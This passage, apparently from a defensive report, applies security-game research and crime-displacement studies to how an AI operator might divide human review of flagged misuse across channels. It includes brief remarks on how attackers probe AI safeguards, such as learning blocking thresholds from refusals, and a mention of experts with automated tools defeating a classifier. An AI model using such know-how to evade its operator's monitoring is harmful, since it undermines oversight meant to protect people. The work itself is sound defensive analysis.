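Yan and colleagues sort alerts into types, such as "employee and patient share an address". Each type has a cost per alert, usually the time an investigation takes, and the auditor has a total budget. The auditor chooses

- an order in which to work through the types, drawn at random with set probabilities, and
- a cap on how much of the budget each type can use.

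Potential snoops see these probabilities and caps, but not the order drawn. Each chooses either to open one record or not to snoop. Both sides know how the number of harmless alerts usually varies, but not how many will arrive.

Let Z be the number of alerts of a given type that arrive, C the cost of investigating one, b the cap and B the total budget. The number the auditor investigates is

n = the smallest of Z, b/C and (B − amount spent on earlier types)/C,

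rounded down. The chance of catching an attack that triggers this type of alert is then approximately

P = the average of n/Z,

taken over the possible orders and numbers of alerts.

In the example with two queues, a cap of 500 on each produces the best split whichever queue comes first. An operator could instead drop the caps and toss a coin each morning to decide which queue to read first. On average, reviewers would still read 6.25 percent of text alerts and 25 percent of image alerts. Caps that add up to exactly the budget can waste review time on quiet days. If only 300 image alerts arrived, 200 reviews would go unused while thousands of text alerts went unread, so an operator would want to set the caps somewhat higher and also randomize the order.

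Finding the best plan is NP-hard, even when the order is fixed and only the caps must be chosen. Yan and colleagues prove this by showing that a solution would also solve the knapsack problem, the problem of choosing items to pack for the most value within a weight limit. Their approximate method still came within 1 percent of the best plan in a small artificial case with four alert types, after trying only about 2.5 percent of the possible caps. An operator with one queue per channel could probably find a good enough plan by trial and error.

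They also tested the method on 28 workdays of Vanderbilt's logs. They sampled 50 employees and 50 patients and used seven alert types, which together averaged about 420 alerts, a small part of the hospital's daily load. They compared the game's plan with three simpler policies: a random order of types, random caps, and a fixed order that starts with the most damaging violations. The game's plan clearly did best. Random caps came next, partly because the auditor could still choose the best order for them. The fixed order tended to do very badly because employees could predict which alerts nobody would reach. The results were similar on a public set of 1,000 credit applications.

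In the hospital test, the auditor's loss fell to zero with a budget of 90 or more investigations, under a quarter of the average number of alerts, because every potential snoop gave up. This result depends heavily on the penalty for getting caught. Yan and colleagues invented the payoffs, in which a snoop gained between 10 and 27 for a successful violation, lost 15 if caught, and lost 1 for any attempt. With those payoffs, an employee would give up the least rewarding violation only if the chance of detection was at least 36 percent. Investigating about a fifth of the alerts would not normally produce that chance for every type of violation, so the result presumably also depends on which violations the sampled employees could commit. With no penalty, the required chance would rise to 90 percent. A hospital employee can lose a career over one lookup, while the user of a free chatbot may lose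 only an account, so an AI operator should not expect a similar budget to deter everyone.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume that the auditor knows who the potential attackers are, that the attackers are fully rational, and that each attack is instantaneous. They also didn't establish how sensitive the results are to the payoffs.

### When both sides learn

Yan's auditor commits to a plan before seeing the day's alerts and does not look beyond that day. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) removes both restrictions. The defender sees how many alerts of each type are currently unread, then divides the budget among the types. The attacker knows those numbers, past investigations and the defender's randomized policy, but not which alerts the defender is about to read.

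There are far too many possible policies to list, so Tong and colleagues build up a small collection with a procedure called a double oracle:

1. Start with a few simple policies for each side.
2. Calculate the equilibrium of the game in which each side can only mix the policies it already has.
3. Train a neural network for each side, by trial and error, to find a policy that does well against the other side's current mix.
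4. Add the new policies to the collection and repeat until neither side can gain much from another one.

Nothing guarantees that this process ends, but in their experiments it took fewer than 15 rounds.

They tested it first on intrusion detection, using recorded traffic from a small network and Suricata, a widely used open-source detector. They multiplied the harmless alerts by 100 to imitate a large organization, which brought the total to about 92,000 alerts every half hour. The defender could investigate between 500 and 1,500 of them. The learned policy did 50 percent better than dividing the budget equally among alert types. Equal division did much better than following Suricata's built-in priorities, which are fixed and therefore predictable.

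Part of the improvement came from knowing how many alerts each attack triggers, since investigating any one of them exposes the attack. A password-guessing attack set off 1,230 alerts of one type, among about 7,200 harmless ones, so reading 20 alerts of that type at random would catch it about 96 percent of the time. A web attack set off only six, among about 1,600 harmless ones, so reading 20 at random would catch it about 7 percent of the time. A single harmful request to an AI system is more like the web attack, because it may raise only one flag. A long conversation that raises several flags gives reviewers more chances to catch it, if they read the whole conversation when one flag comes up.

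The other test used about 285,000 card transactions, fewer than 500 of them fraudulent. The learned policy typically beat the alternatives, including Yan's method and an earlier game-theoretic one, by at least 25 percent. Those two methods sometimes did worse than dividing the budget equally, which Tong and colleagues attribute to the methods planning for only one period at a time.

Operators will rarely know how many attacks to expect, but misjudging the attacker's budget by half raised the defender's loss by only about 5 percent in intrusion detection and by less than 10 percent in fraud detection. Guessing too low was slightly better than guessing too high in the fraud test but slightly worse in the intrusion test, so neither error is a safe default.

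In the fraud test, the learned policy, which assumes a clever attacker, did worse than Yan's method against a crude attacker who went for the most valuable frauds. Yan's method beat it by 8 percent with a small budget and 13 percent with a large one. Against an attacker who planned properly, Yan's method could do nearly 18 percent worse than the learned policy.

In *SAC-AP*, Chavali, Gupta and Saxena (2022) repeated both tests with a different learning algorithm and cut the defender's loss by up to a further 30 percent. This suggests that the original study's policies were sometimes well short of the best available. A team without the staff to train and check such a system could still adopt two of its simpler features by looking at the queues before dividing the day's reviews and reading every alert of any type that harmless users almost never trigger.

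### Delays, floods, mistakes and missing skills

The two-queue example leaves out several complications that real review teams face. The table shows how each would change the best division of 1,000 reviews, and what the attacker would gain if the operator kept splitting reviewing time equally between the two queues.

| Complication | Best split (text / images) | Attacker's gain, best split | Attacker's gain, old plan |
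|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 / 500 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| Reviewers miss one in five of the attacks they read | 417 / 583 | 7.67 | 8.00 |
| Half the harm occurs before review | 167 / 833 | 7.92 | 8.75 |
| Image alerts double to 4,000 | 143 / 857 | 7.86 | 8.75 |
| Image alerts take twice as long to read | 143 / 429 | 7.86 | 8.75 |
| Only 300 reviews a day by people qualified to judge images | 700 / 300 | 8.50 | Not possible |

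In every case but the last, the best response is to move reviewing time to images. When reviews become less effective or the queue grows, the operator has to concentrate on the more valuable channel, as it would with a smaller team.

**Delay.** If reviewers read alerts in order of arrival, the 10,000 daily alerts would create a backlog of 270,000 after 30 days, and a new alert would then wait nine months. An operator with too few reviewers therefore has to drop most alerts quickly. Holding every suspicious request until someone had read it would be safer, but about 9,000 requests a day, nearly all harmless, would never get an answer.

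How much a delay matters depends on the harm. A reviewer who reads a case an hour after the system gave dangerous instructions can only limit what follows, perhaps by closing the account. A threat to kill someone by the end of the month leaves the reviewer more time, as the Florida case showed.

Lykouris and Weng studied how to manage such delays. Platforms usually send a post to reviewers if its score falls between two fixed thresholds, which leaves too many cases on busy days and idle reviewers on quiet ones. Their rule instead compares the harm expected from relying on the software alone with the length of the queue. A case joins the queue if

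w × r × ℓ > the number of similar cases already waiting,

where r is the expected harm per period if nobody reviews the case, ℓ is the number of periods for which the harm can continue, and w is a weight the operator chooses. With a weight of 100, a case with an expected harm of 0.05 per period that could continue for 20 periods would join only if fewer than 100 similar cases were waiting.

They prove that this rule handles long-lasting harm much better than relying only on software or only on people. If harmful posts could stay up 100 times as long, the extra loss from their rule would grow roughly tenfold, while the loss from either alternative would grow about a hundredfold. They also recommend grouping cases that take a similar time to review instead of keeping a separate queue for every type. For the service described earlier, with four channels and thirteen categories of harm, this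 could reduce 52 queues to a handful.

Their model accounts for unpredictable surges but not for an attacker who exploits them. A rule that admits fewer cases to review when queues are long gives less protection at those times. An operator who expects deliberate attacks might reserve some reviews each day for a random sample of the cases the rule rejects.

**Floods.** A surge of alerts can come from a news event, a faulty classifier update or someone deliberately filling the queue. Yan and colleagues assume that nobody would manipulate the number of alerts, because doing so in a hospital would not be worthwhile. That assumption is less safe for an AI service, where an account may be free and sending messages is easy. Grouping alerts from the same account would turn many floods into a few cases, and Tong and colleagues recommend combining related alerts before deciding what to investigate.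 In the example, moving reviews to the flooded queue recovers most of the lost protection, but only if the operator notices the surge in time.

**Mistakes.** Yan's model and Lykouris and Weng's model both assume that reviewers always judge cases correctly. Suppose instead that one alert in a hundred is genuine, and that reviewers recognize 80 percent of attacks but wrongly confirm 1 percent of harmless cases. In 1,000 reviews, they would act against 8 attackers and about 10 innocent users. Having a second person read every confirmed case would add only about 18 reviews and would prevent many of the wrongful actions, unless both readers tended to make the same mistakes.

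A reviewer can read a typical text case in three minutes, so watching a 20-minute video in full takes as long as reading nearly seven text cases. Transcripts and selected frames save time but may leave out the harmful part. A shortage of skills is harder to fix than a shortage of time, because a text reviewer with time to spare still can't judge a recording in a language they don't speak. In the last row of the table, the operator still has 1,000 reviews a day, but only 300 can go to images, so the attacker gains 8.5. Training some text reviewers to handle 200 image cases a day would bring that back to 7.5.

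Reviewers' decisions also train the classifiers. If nobody reads the alerts from a channel, the operator never finds out how often the classifier is wrong there. Lykouris and Weng therefore send some cases to reviewers mainly to train the classifiers, but let at most one such case wait for review at a time so that training doesn't take too much reviewer time away from enforcement.

### What companies disclose about review

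Using these models requires the number of alerts and reviews in each queue, and AI companies have published very little about either. From July to September 2026, OpenAI referred over 200 cases to law enforcement, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison. That is just over two referrals a day. Reviewers would have been reading about 220 cases a day if one in 100 led to a referral, or about 22,000 if one in 10,000 did.

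Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" of reviewers that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. OpenAI also refers to a small team, but neither description gives enough detail to calculate what share of flags people read.

Some kinds of harm have had no review queue. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at one time looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company therefore did not see how widespread the disturbing conversations were. Dividing reviewers differently among the existing queues would not have helped, because no system was flagging those conversations.

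Less is public about Anthropic. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the commentator Brinsa (2026) counted two voluntary reports from the company to police within six weeks and found no published threshold for making them. Two cases are too few to show how Anthropic sets its priorities.

Social media companies have sometimes been more open. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023, which were about 15,000 reviewers and 60 billion posts a month, or 4 million posts per reviewer. The figures are old and count all posts, not just flagged ones, but with that many posts, platforms need software to choose which ones people read.

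Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many reviewers it employs, how many cases its classifiers flag, how long those cases wait or how often reviewers overturn a flag. There also seems to be no public breakdown of reviews by channel or language, so outsiders can't tell whether a flagged recording is as likely to reach a person as a flagged message. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. Counts of flags and completed reviews for each channel would be more useful in that report than another total of police referrals.

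## What attackers know and how they choose

In the security game, attackers know exactly how the operator divides its checks and always pick the best channel. Researchers have relaxed both assumptions and tested the resulting models, mostly on students and online workers.

### Attackers who usually choose well

In the running example, the best coverage leaves the attacker an expected gain of 5.11 through images, text or audio, and 4 through video, which is not covered. An attacker who always picks the channel with the highest expected gain would never use video, but a real person might, through carelessness or because a video is what they have at hand.

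Quantal response is a standard way to allow for this. It assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. In the form that Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, use, the probability of an attack on channel i is

qᵢ = e^(λUᵢ) ÷ (the sum of e^(λU) over all channels),

where Uᵢ is the attacker's expected gain on channel i and λ is the attacker's sensitivity to differences in gain. At λ = 0 the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches the best response.

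At λ = 1, the attacker sends about 10 percent of attacks through video and about 30 percent through each of the other channels, including images. The meaning of λ depends on the scale of the payoffs. Yang and colleagues estimated it at 0.55 and 0.76 in games with payoffs between −10 and 10, so a value of 1 describes an attacker who chooses slightly more carefully than their players did.

These errors help the operator, whose expected loss falls from 5.11 to 5.00. The best coverage against this attacker moves about two percentage points from audio, mostly to images, but lowers the loss only to 4.98. If the attacker turned out to choose perfectly, the loss under the adjusted plan would be 5.22 rather than 5.11, so the operator has little reason to change the original plan.

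The attacker's errors in choosing a channel matter much more when the operator's losses differ from the attacker's gains. If a successful video attack caused the operator a loss of 20 but was still worth 4 to the attacker, an attacker who chose perfectly would still ignore video. An attacker with λ = 1 would sometimes choose it, and the operator's expected loss would be 6.59. Giving video 20 percent of the coverage, while keeping the attacker's gains on the other three channels equal to one another, would lower that loss to 5.92. Against an attacker who chose perfectly, the same plan would raise the loss from 5.11 to 5.62.

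Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, doubted that people calculate expected gains at all. Their model, SUQR (subjective utility quantal response), keeps the formula above but replaces λU with a weighted sum of the figures that players see:

w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty.

The weights estimated from the choices of 33 people were −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. An extra ten percentage points of coverage therefore deterred players about as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points. The table applies the models to the best coverage in the running example. The last column assumes that the operator loses 20 if a video attack succeeds.

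| Model of the attacker | Image | Text | Audio | Video | Operator's loss | Loss if video costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | Any of these three | – | – | 0% | 5.11 | 5.11 |
| Quantal response, λ = 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 5.00 | 6.59 |
| SUQR, online workers' weights | 4% | 7% | 29% | 59% | 4.45 | 13.96 |
| SUQR, security experts' weights | 6% | 9% | 31% | 54% | 4.51 | 13.15 |

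SUQR predicts that more than half of the attacks will go to the channel that a perfect chooser would never attack. The exact shares are doubtful, because the weights come from games with more targets and with penalties for getting caught. But SUQR predicted players' choices much better than ordinary quantal response did. In a test with 100 sets of payoffs, the choices were statistically consistent with SUQR in 51 percent of cases and with quantal response in 8 percent. An operator who leaves a channel open because attackers should not want it is relying heavily on attackers to calculate their best option correctly.

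### Guarding against errors without predicting them

Robust methods avoid estimating how often people make each mistake. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, devised one called COBRA (Combined Observability and Rationality Assumption). It assumes that the attacker may choose any target whose expected gain is within a margin ε of the best, and it finds the coverage that

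maximizes the defender's worst payoff over all the targets within that margin.

With the best coverage in the running example, the attacker expects 1.11 less from video than from the other channels. A margin of 1 therefore excludes video, while a margin of 2.5, the value in Pita and colleagues' experiments, includes it. If a video attack caused the operator a loss of 20, COBRA with a margin of 2.5 would put just over 21 percent of the coverage on video. That would push video outside the margin and hold the loss to about 5.65. Quantal response led to nearly the same coverage. COBRA doesn't need an estimate of λ, but the operator still has to choose ε.

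Pita and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game, guarding against these errors produces the ordinary solution, because any mistake by the attacker helps the defender. The operator therefore needs to worry about irrational attackers mainly where an attack through a channel could do far more harm than the channel's appeal to attackers suggests.

COBRA also allows for attackers who know little about the coverage. People with no information tend to assume that all possibilities are equally likely, and they are slow to abandon that assumption. COBRA represents this as

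believed coverage = α × equal coverage + (1 − α) × actual coverage,

where α is 1 for someone who has seen nothing and 0 for someone who knows the plan. In the running example, an attacker with α = 1 expects 25 percent coverage everywhere and chooses images. An operator who was sure of this could watch only images and stop every attack, but an attacker who knew better would use text and gain 8.

*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, by Pita, John and colleagues, presents a later method, MATCH, that limits the damage from an attacker's mistake. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the defender loses at most β times what the attacker loses by making the mistake.

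### What players did in the laboratory

Researchers compared these methods in games where people earned small sums by attacking targets that a computer defended. Kar, Fang and colleagues, in *A Game of Thrones*, extended the experiments to repeated play, with volunteers playing the role of poachers in a wildlife park.

| Experiment | Players | Targets and guards | What players saw of the coverage | Best defense overall |
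|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pita and colleagues | 178 engineering students in the main tests | 8 doors, 3 pirates | Nothing, 5 or 20 past placements, or exact probabilities | COBRA |
| Yang and colleagues | Online workers, at least 80 per game | 8 gates, 3 guards | Exact probabilities | Quantal response |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 547 people, including security experts | 8 gates, 3 guards, or 24 gates, 9 guards | Exact probabilities | SUQR |
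| Kar and colleagues | Online workers, about 38 per test in all five rounds | 25 park squares, 9 rangers | Exact probabilities | SHARP, an adaptive form of SUQR |

Players always saw what they could win or lose at each target. In the door and gate games, rewards ran from 1 to 10 points and penalties from −1 to −10. The students started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents a point, while Yang and colleagues' online workers received 50 cents plus a cent a point. In the poaching game, rewards depended on how many animals were in a square and how far the square was from the start.

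The standard solution, which assumes the attacker chooses perfectly, sometimes did badly. In one pirate game where students saw the exact probabilities, it earned the defender an average of −2.19, while a version of COBRA earned −0.33. Only 7.5 to 20 percent of students, depending on how much they had seen, chose a door as good for the defender as the one the standard solution predicted. The standard solution also did worse than maximin, a plan that protects the defender against the worst possible choice of target.

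Pita and colleagues chose three of their four sets of payoffs so that small errors by the attacker would hurt the defender, which favored their method, COBRA. With the fourth set, which was zero-sum, no version of COBRA that they tested beat the standard coverage once players had seen 20 placements or the exact probabilities. COBRA helped when players had seen only five placements.

Yang and colleagues' quantal-response strategies did significantly better than COBRA with five of seven sets of payoffs. MATCH then beat quantal response, and SUQR beat MATCH with 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and lost with one. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same description of how players weigh coverage and reward, and tuned its β, SUQR's lead shrank to five wins and three losses. Much of SUQR's advantage therefore came from its better description of people, which a robust method like MATCH can also use.

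Nguyen and colleagues also recruited 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Fitting ordinary quantal response gave a λ of 0.91 for them and 0.77 for online workers, so the experts chose somewhat better but still far from perfectly. SUQR did better than the standard solution against the experts with all 22 sets of payoffs, significantly so with 19.

The repeated games showed that learning from past attacks can mislead a defender. Kar and colleagues fitted SUQR to the first round and found a positive weight on coverage, which implied that poachers preferred squares with more ranger coverage. A defender acting on that result would have guarded the same squares every time and left the rest permanently open. The researchers corrected the model by allowing for the way people misjudge probabilities. Even so, in the second round every learned model except SHARP did significantly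 worse than maximin. In one park, the corrected SUQR scored −5.26, maximin −0.18 and SHARP −0.10.

More data of the same kind would not have solved the problem, because it would have shown only how players reacted to the coverage levels they had seen. SHARP gives less weight to early data and accounts for players' earlier successes and failures. Seventy-five percent of players who succeeded in one round attacked a similar target in the next, compared with 52 percent of those who failed. An AI operator who fitted a model to last month's attacks and immediately reallocated monitoring could make the same mistake.

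A related model had only partial success with real poachers in Uganda. Perrault and colleagues attribute this to having few recorded attacks and to rangers missing snares. They describe a move to more sophisticated machine learning.

The experiments show that people given a simple table of odds and payoffs, even trained analysts, often fail to choose the best option. In the poaching game, players also seemed to overestimate high coverage and underestimate low or medium coverage. The experiments can't show how often someone planning a serious crime would make those mistakes. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that test subjects necessarily differ from actual attackers. The volunteers risked losing 15 cents rather than going to prison, and they had neither weeks to prepare nor a strong motive to find help. Real attackers also lack the volunteers' printed list of payoffs. The fitted values of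 λ should therefore serve as examples for testing a plan, not as estimates of how AI misusers behave.

### When watching is expensive

An, Kempe and colleagues, in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, model an attacker who chooses correctly but has seen the defender only a few times. The attacker starts with a belief about the coverage and updates it after each observation. In the simplest version, with one guard and no reason to expect any target to get more protection than another, the believed coverage is

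(times seen guarded + 1) ÷ (number of observations + number of targets).

Suppose an attacker has learned that the single monitoring team spent two of its four shifts on images, one on text and one on audio. Using the formula, the attacker would estimate coverage at 37.5 percent for images, 25 percent each for text and audio, and 12.5 percent for video. The attacker would then choose images and expect to gain 6.25, but the true expected gain under the best coverage is 5.11.

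A defender who knows how little the attacker has seen can exploit such mistakes. An and colleagues simulated random games with five targets, one guard and payoffs between −100 and 100. When the attacker had made only one observation, a defender who planned for a perfect observer scored an average of 49.3 points less than one who used the best plan for that attacker. The average gap was 26.2 points when the attacker had made ten observations.

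These figures probably overstate what an operator would gain. By default, the simulated attackers started out believing that coverage was equal, as firmly as if they had already made 55 observations, so ten new ones hardly changed their belief. The advantage was smaller when the attackers started with a belief based on a game-theoretic solution. The defender also knew the attackers' initial belief, which an AI operator would not.

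Underestimating how much the attacker has observed is also risky. When the defender planned for one observation and the attacker had made ten, the loss was 41.0 points, considerably worse than when the defender planned for a perfect observer. With those numbers reversed, the loss was 21.3 points. An operator who has to guess should therefore overestimate the attacker's surveillance.

Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the best coverage is the same whether or not attackers can see it. This is consistent with these results because their attacker works out the defender's plan correctly even without seeing it, whereas An and colleagues' attacker holds a mistaken belief. In the running example, the standard plan limits the expected loss to 5.11 whatever the attacker believes. An operator who plans for an observer who isn't there may miss a chance to do better, but still has that guarantee.

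Surveillance can be slow and dangerous for the attacker. Zhang and Luo's *Security Games with Partial Surveillance* models an attacker who watches only some targets for fear of getting caught. *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, by An, Brown and colleagues, considers when an attacker should strike if surveillance has a cost. If surveillance is free, the attacker in the limited-surveillance model keeps watching until the defender's strategy is fully known, and the standard solution is again the best one.

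### How much AI misusers can see

Users of an AI service can gather information more easily than someone watching an airport. They can work from home, and the service's responses show them at once whether each request succeeded. This lets them find out which channel works without knowing how much monitoring each channel gets.

Attackers learn something when a check blocks their request, but they learn nothing from a silent flag sent to a reviewer unless the operator later acts on it. An operator should therefore assume that determined attackers can learn roughly how strict the blocking thresholds are on each channel. They will probably know much less about which flagged cases people read. Keeping the review pattern secret is still a weak reason to leave a valuable channel open, since a few bans or a leak could reveal it.

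Kim and colleagues take a similar position on audits of training data. They consider full observability unrealistic but assume it to be conservative, because a policy that survives partial leaks should also do well in milder conditions. This reasoning holds in the running example, where the operator loses exactly what the attacker gains. It can fail when the operator's loss differs from the attacker's gain, as in the example where the operator loses 20 from a video attack. A channel where an attack could do exceptional harm needs some coverage even if no clever attacker would choose it.

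### A mixture of attackers

The case for assuming rational choice is getting stronger for attackers who use automated tools. Automated search can compare many more options than a person would, without a person's boredom or errors in judging probabilities. Experts with automated tools defeated one of Anthropic's classifier systems after paid testers had failed. In the quantal-response model, more rational choice corresponds to a higher λ. Raising λ to 5 in the running example reduces video's share of attacks from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent.

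At the other extreme, some people never compare channels. The Florida man who typed threats into ChatGPT, for example, shows no sign of having done so. Someone who asks for harmful help on impulse will probably type the request and may give up if the system refuses.

A single intermediate λ describes neither group well. Laboratory evidence also points towards a mixture. Dehghani Abbasi, Ben-Asher and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that players fall into distinct groups. The table shows the operator's expected loss in the running example when some attackers always use text and the rest choose perfectly.

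| Coverage of image / text / audio / video | No text-only attackers | 40% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 / 36 / 15 / 0 (standard plan) | 5.11 | 5.11 | 5.11 | 5.11 |
| 40 / 60 / 0 / 0 | 6.00 | 4.88 | 4.04 | 3.48 |
| 0 / 100 / 0 / 0 | 10.00 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The standard plan is best if less than about 32 percent of attackers are text-only, and watching only text is best above about 56 percent. These percentages should measure potential harm rather than the number of people. A thousand impulsive users may matter less than one capable group that searches, so an operator might reasonably choose the middle plan even when most attackers use only text.

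Attack counts under a single monitoring plan are not enough to estimate the mixture. If 100 of 1,000 recorded attacks used video under the standard plan, a quantal response model with a λ of about 1 would fit the data. But the same count could come from 100 people who can use only video and 900 who choose perfectly. The operator could distinguish these cases by raising video coverage to 20 percent for a random group of accounts and adjusting the other channels as before. Once attackers had noticed the change, careless choosers would make about 29 video attempts per 1,000 attacks, while the people who can use only video would still make 100.

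Such a trial works only if attackers can notice the change, for example because they get more refusals, and the operator measures attempts equally well in both groups. Records of individual accounts would also show whether users stop after a refusal, try again in the same channel or switch to another. Kim and colleagues suggest learning about attackers from logs of attempts to defeat safeguards and from authorized tests, but consider this an unsolved problem. Both sources are skewed, because the logs contain only the attempts the operator noticed and professional testers are paid to look for weaknesses.

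## Whether attackers switch when one channel is guarded

Spreading monitoring so that no channel is notably weaker than the others makes sense only if attackers would otherwise switch to the weak one. Researchers have looked for such switching among terrorists, drunk drivers, fish sellers, street criminals and cocaine traffickers. Their results range from full displacement to the opposite, in which guarding one place also protects nearby places.

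### Metal detectors and other kinds of terrorism

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and far fewer hijackings occurred over the next three years. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler asked what happened to other kinds of attack. They analyzed quarterly figures on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 using vector autoregression, a statistical method in which the number of attacks of each type can depend on earlier numbers of every type. They then tested whether the figures shifted when a new policy began.

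The detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage-taking in barricaded buildings increased. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that Enders found terrorists replaced hijackings one for one with other logistically complex attacks, such as kidnappings. They switched to similar attacks rather than the easiest ones. Some types of attack also rose and fell together, so a policy against one could reduce another.

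This is the best-known case of full displacement, but there was no control group, so anything else that changed around 1973 could have contributed. One-for-one substitution also refers to the number of attacks, not deaths, so total harm could have risen or fallen.

Better evidence on counterterrorism is scarce. Chicago Policy Review's *The Billion Dollar Question* (2016) describes a review that began with more than 20,000 documents and found only seven studies that met its minimum criteria. Those seven studies also linked metal detectors to fewer hijackings and more attacks of other types. Public Safety Canada, summarizing a systematic review, says only that there may be a substitution effect.

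### Rotating and fixed checkpoints in Rajasthan

A randomized trial can separate the effect of a guard from other changes. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a police campaign against drunk driving in the Indian state of Rajasthan. The police had hardly ever checked drivers for alcohol before. Even during the campaign, surveyors who visited police stations in the control group on 925 nights saw a checkpoint on only seven.

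The trial covered 223 police stations in 2010 and 2011. Each station's chief named the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. Some stations then held all their checkpoints on the best road, some rotated them among the three at random, and the control stations held none. The checkpoints ran one to three times a week for one to three months. The researchers counted accidents across each station's whole area, so the count would include crashes by drunk drivers who changed roads.

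Rotating checkpoints cut night-time accidents by 35 percent and night-time deaths by 36 percent, although the figure for deaths is less certain. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. (The paper's abstract gives 17 and 25 percent for rotating checkpoints, but the main text gives those figures as averages over all stations that held checkpoints.) Police at fixed checkpoints also caught fewer drunk drivers per night the more often they checked, which suggests that drivers were avoiding the road.

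The last night of checks suggests that ordinary displacement does not fully explain this. Soon after the campaign, the police were supposed to hold one checkpoint on the second-best road in every area, but only about 60 percent of stations did. Where checkpoints had rotated during the campaign, these final checks caught 63 percent fewer drunk drivers than in the control areas. Where all the earlier checkpoints had been on the best road, they still caught 32 percent fewer, even though the second-best road had been unguarded. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, cite an earlier version of the trial as showing that "drunks just take other routes", which oversimplifies the result.

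Banerjee and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how drivers learn. In the model, drivers initially expected about a 15 percent chance of meeting a checkpoint on the best road during a crackdown, 12 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. After meeting one on the best road, they assumed the second was risky too and avoided it, but they were more willing to try the third. They found no police there and kept driving drunk. The shift to the third road is an estimate from the fitted model, not a count of drunk drivers there.

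In the model, the best plan also depends heavily on what drivers expect. With 20 checkpoints to use in 120 days, and drivers who knew as little as these did, the police should spread the checkpoints over 100 days and put 12 of them on roads other than the best one. The model predicts that this would cut drunk driving by 67 percent. If drivers already knew the police's habits, a 20-day burst with 90 percent of the checkpoints on the best road would cut it by 97 percent. The remaining 10 percent would still have to go on the other roads, because otherwise drivers would know those roads had no checkpoints.

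An AI operator might also get some protection on channels it doesn't guard. A user whose image request is refused may assume that audio requests will be refused too. This protection would probably fade sooner than it did on the second road, since trying another channel takes seconds and is less risky than driving drunk past the police.

### Fish inspections in Chile

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, studied an offense that people could continue by moving or by hiding it. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. Sellers work in circuits, groups that set up at different street markets on different days of the week. In 2015, the government sent inspectors to 83 of 106 circuits, chosen at random, on schedules that were either easy or hard to predict. The fine was $200, about two weeks' earnings. Trained shoppers posed as customers to find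 out who was still selling hake.

Unpredictable visits reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points compared with circuits that had no inspections. Predictable visits reduced it by 6 points, which could be due to chance. This seems to be partly because sellers obeyed the ban where inspectors came and broke it elsewhere. The same seller was more likely to offer hake at markets and on weekdays without inspections. This comparison is weaker than the main result because the inspectors partly chose which markets in a circuit to visit.

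Sellers also changed their methods. Some hid the hake, and others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it before the ban. By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were doing one or the other. In circuits with inspections but no publicity campaign, sales of openly displayed fresh hake fell by 18 points relative to the control group. When Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak included hidden and frozen fish, the effect shrank to 13 points and was no longer statistically significant. An AI operator who counts only openly harmful requests could likewise mistake a change of method for a drop in misuse.

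More frequent inspections did not clearly help. Weekly visits reduced sales by 16 points, and twice-weekly visits by only 7. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak think sellers learned the inspectors' habits faster when visits were more frequent, but the difference between the two reductions could be due to chance.

The government also ran an information campaign that asked shoppers not to buy hake in September. It reduced sales by about 13 points, a borderline result. Sellers in circuits that had only the campaign did not hide or freeze any fish. When customers don't want the product, a seller gains little by selling it in another market or under the counter. In security-game terms, the campaign lowered the value of the offense instead of the chance of getting away with it. The closest equivalent for an AI operator is training the model to give less useful answers to harmful requests, whichever channel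 they come through.

### Why hot-spot studies find so little displacement

Hot-spot policing concentrates patrols on the few streets or addresses with the most crime. It divides patrols by past incidents, as in the earlier example, so it should work badly if criminals move as readily as the security game assumes.

Hot spots policing seems to work fairly well in practice. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests. Noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder were found in 62 of the tests. The average effect was small, and smaller still in randomized trials. When researchers also measured crime nearby, it was more likely to fall than to rise.

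A study in Jersey City, New Jersey, was designed to look for displacement. According to *Does crime just move around the corner*, police cracked down on two sites but not on the areas next to them, and researchers made more than 6,000 observations of 20 minutes each. Braga and colleagues report that crime fell by 45 percent at a prostitution site and 58 percent at a drug site, and that the neighboring blocks also improved. According to NIJ, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, interviews and fieldwork suggested that offenders were reluctant to move because they preferred familiar circumstances. Some did change their methods to avoid getting caught.

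Other studies found partial displacement. Foot patrols in Philadelphia reduced violent street crime by 23 percent. Some crime moved nearby, but the patrols prevented more than they displaced.

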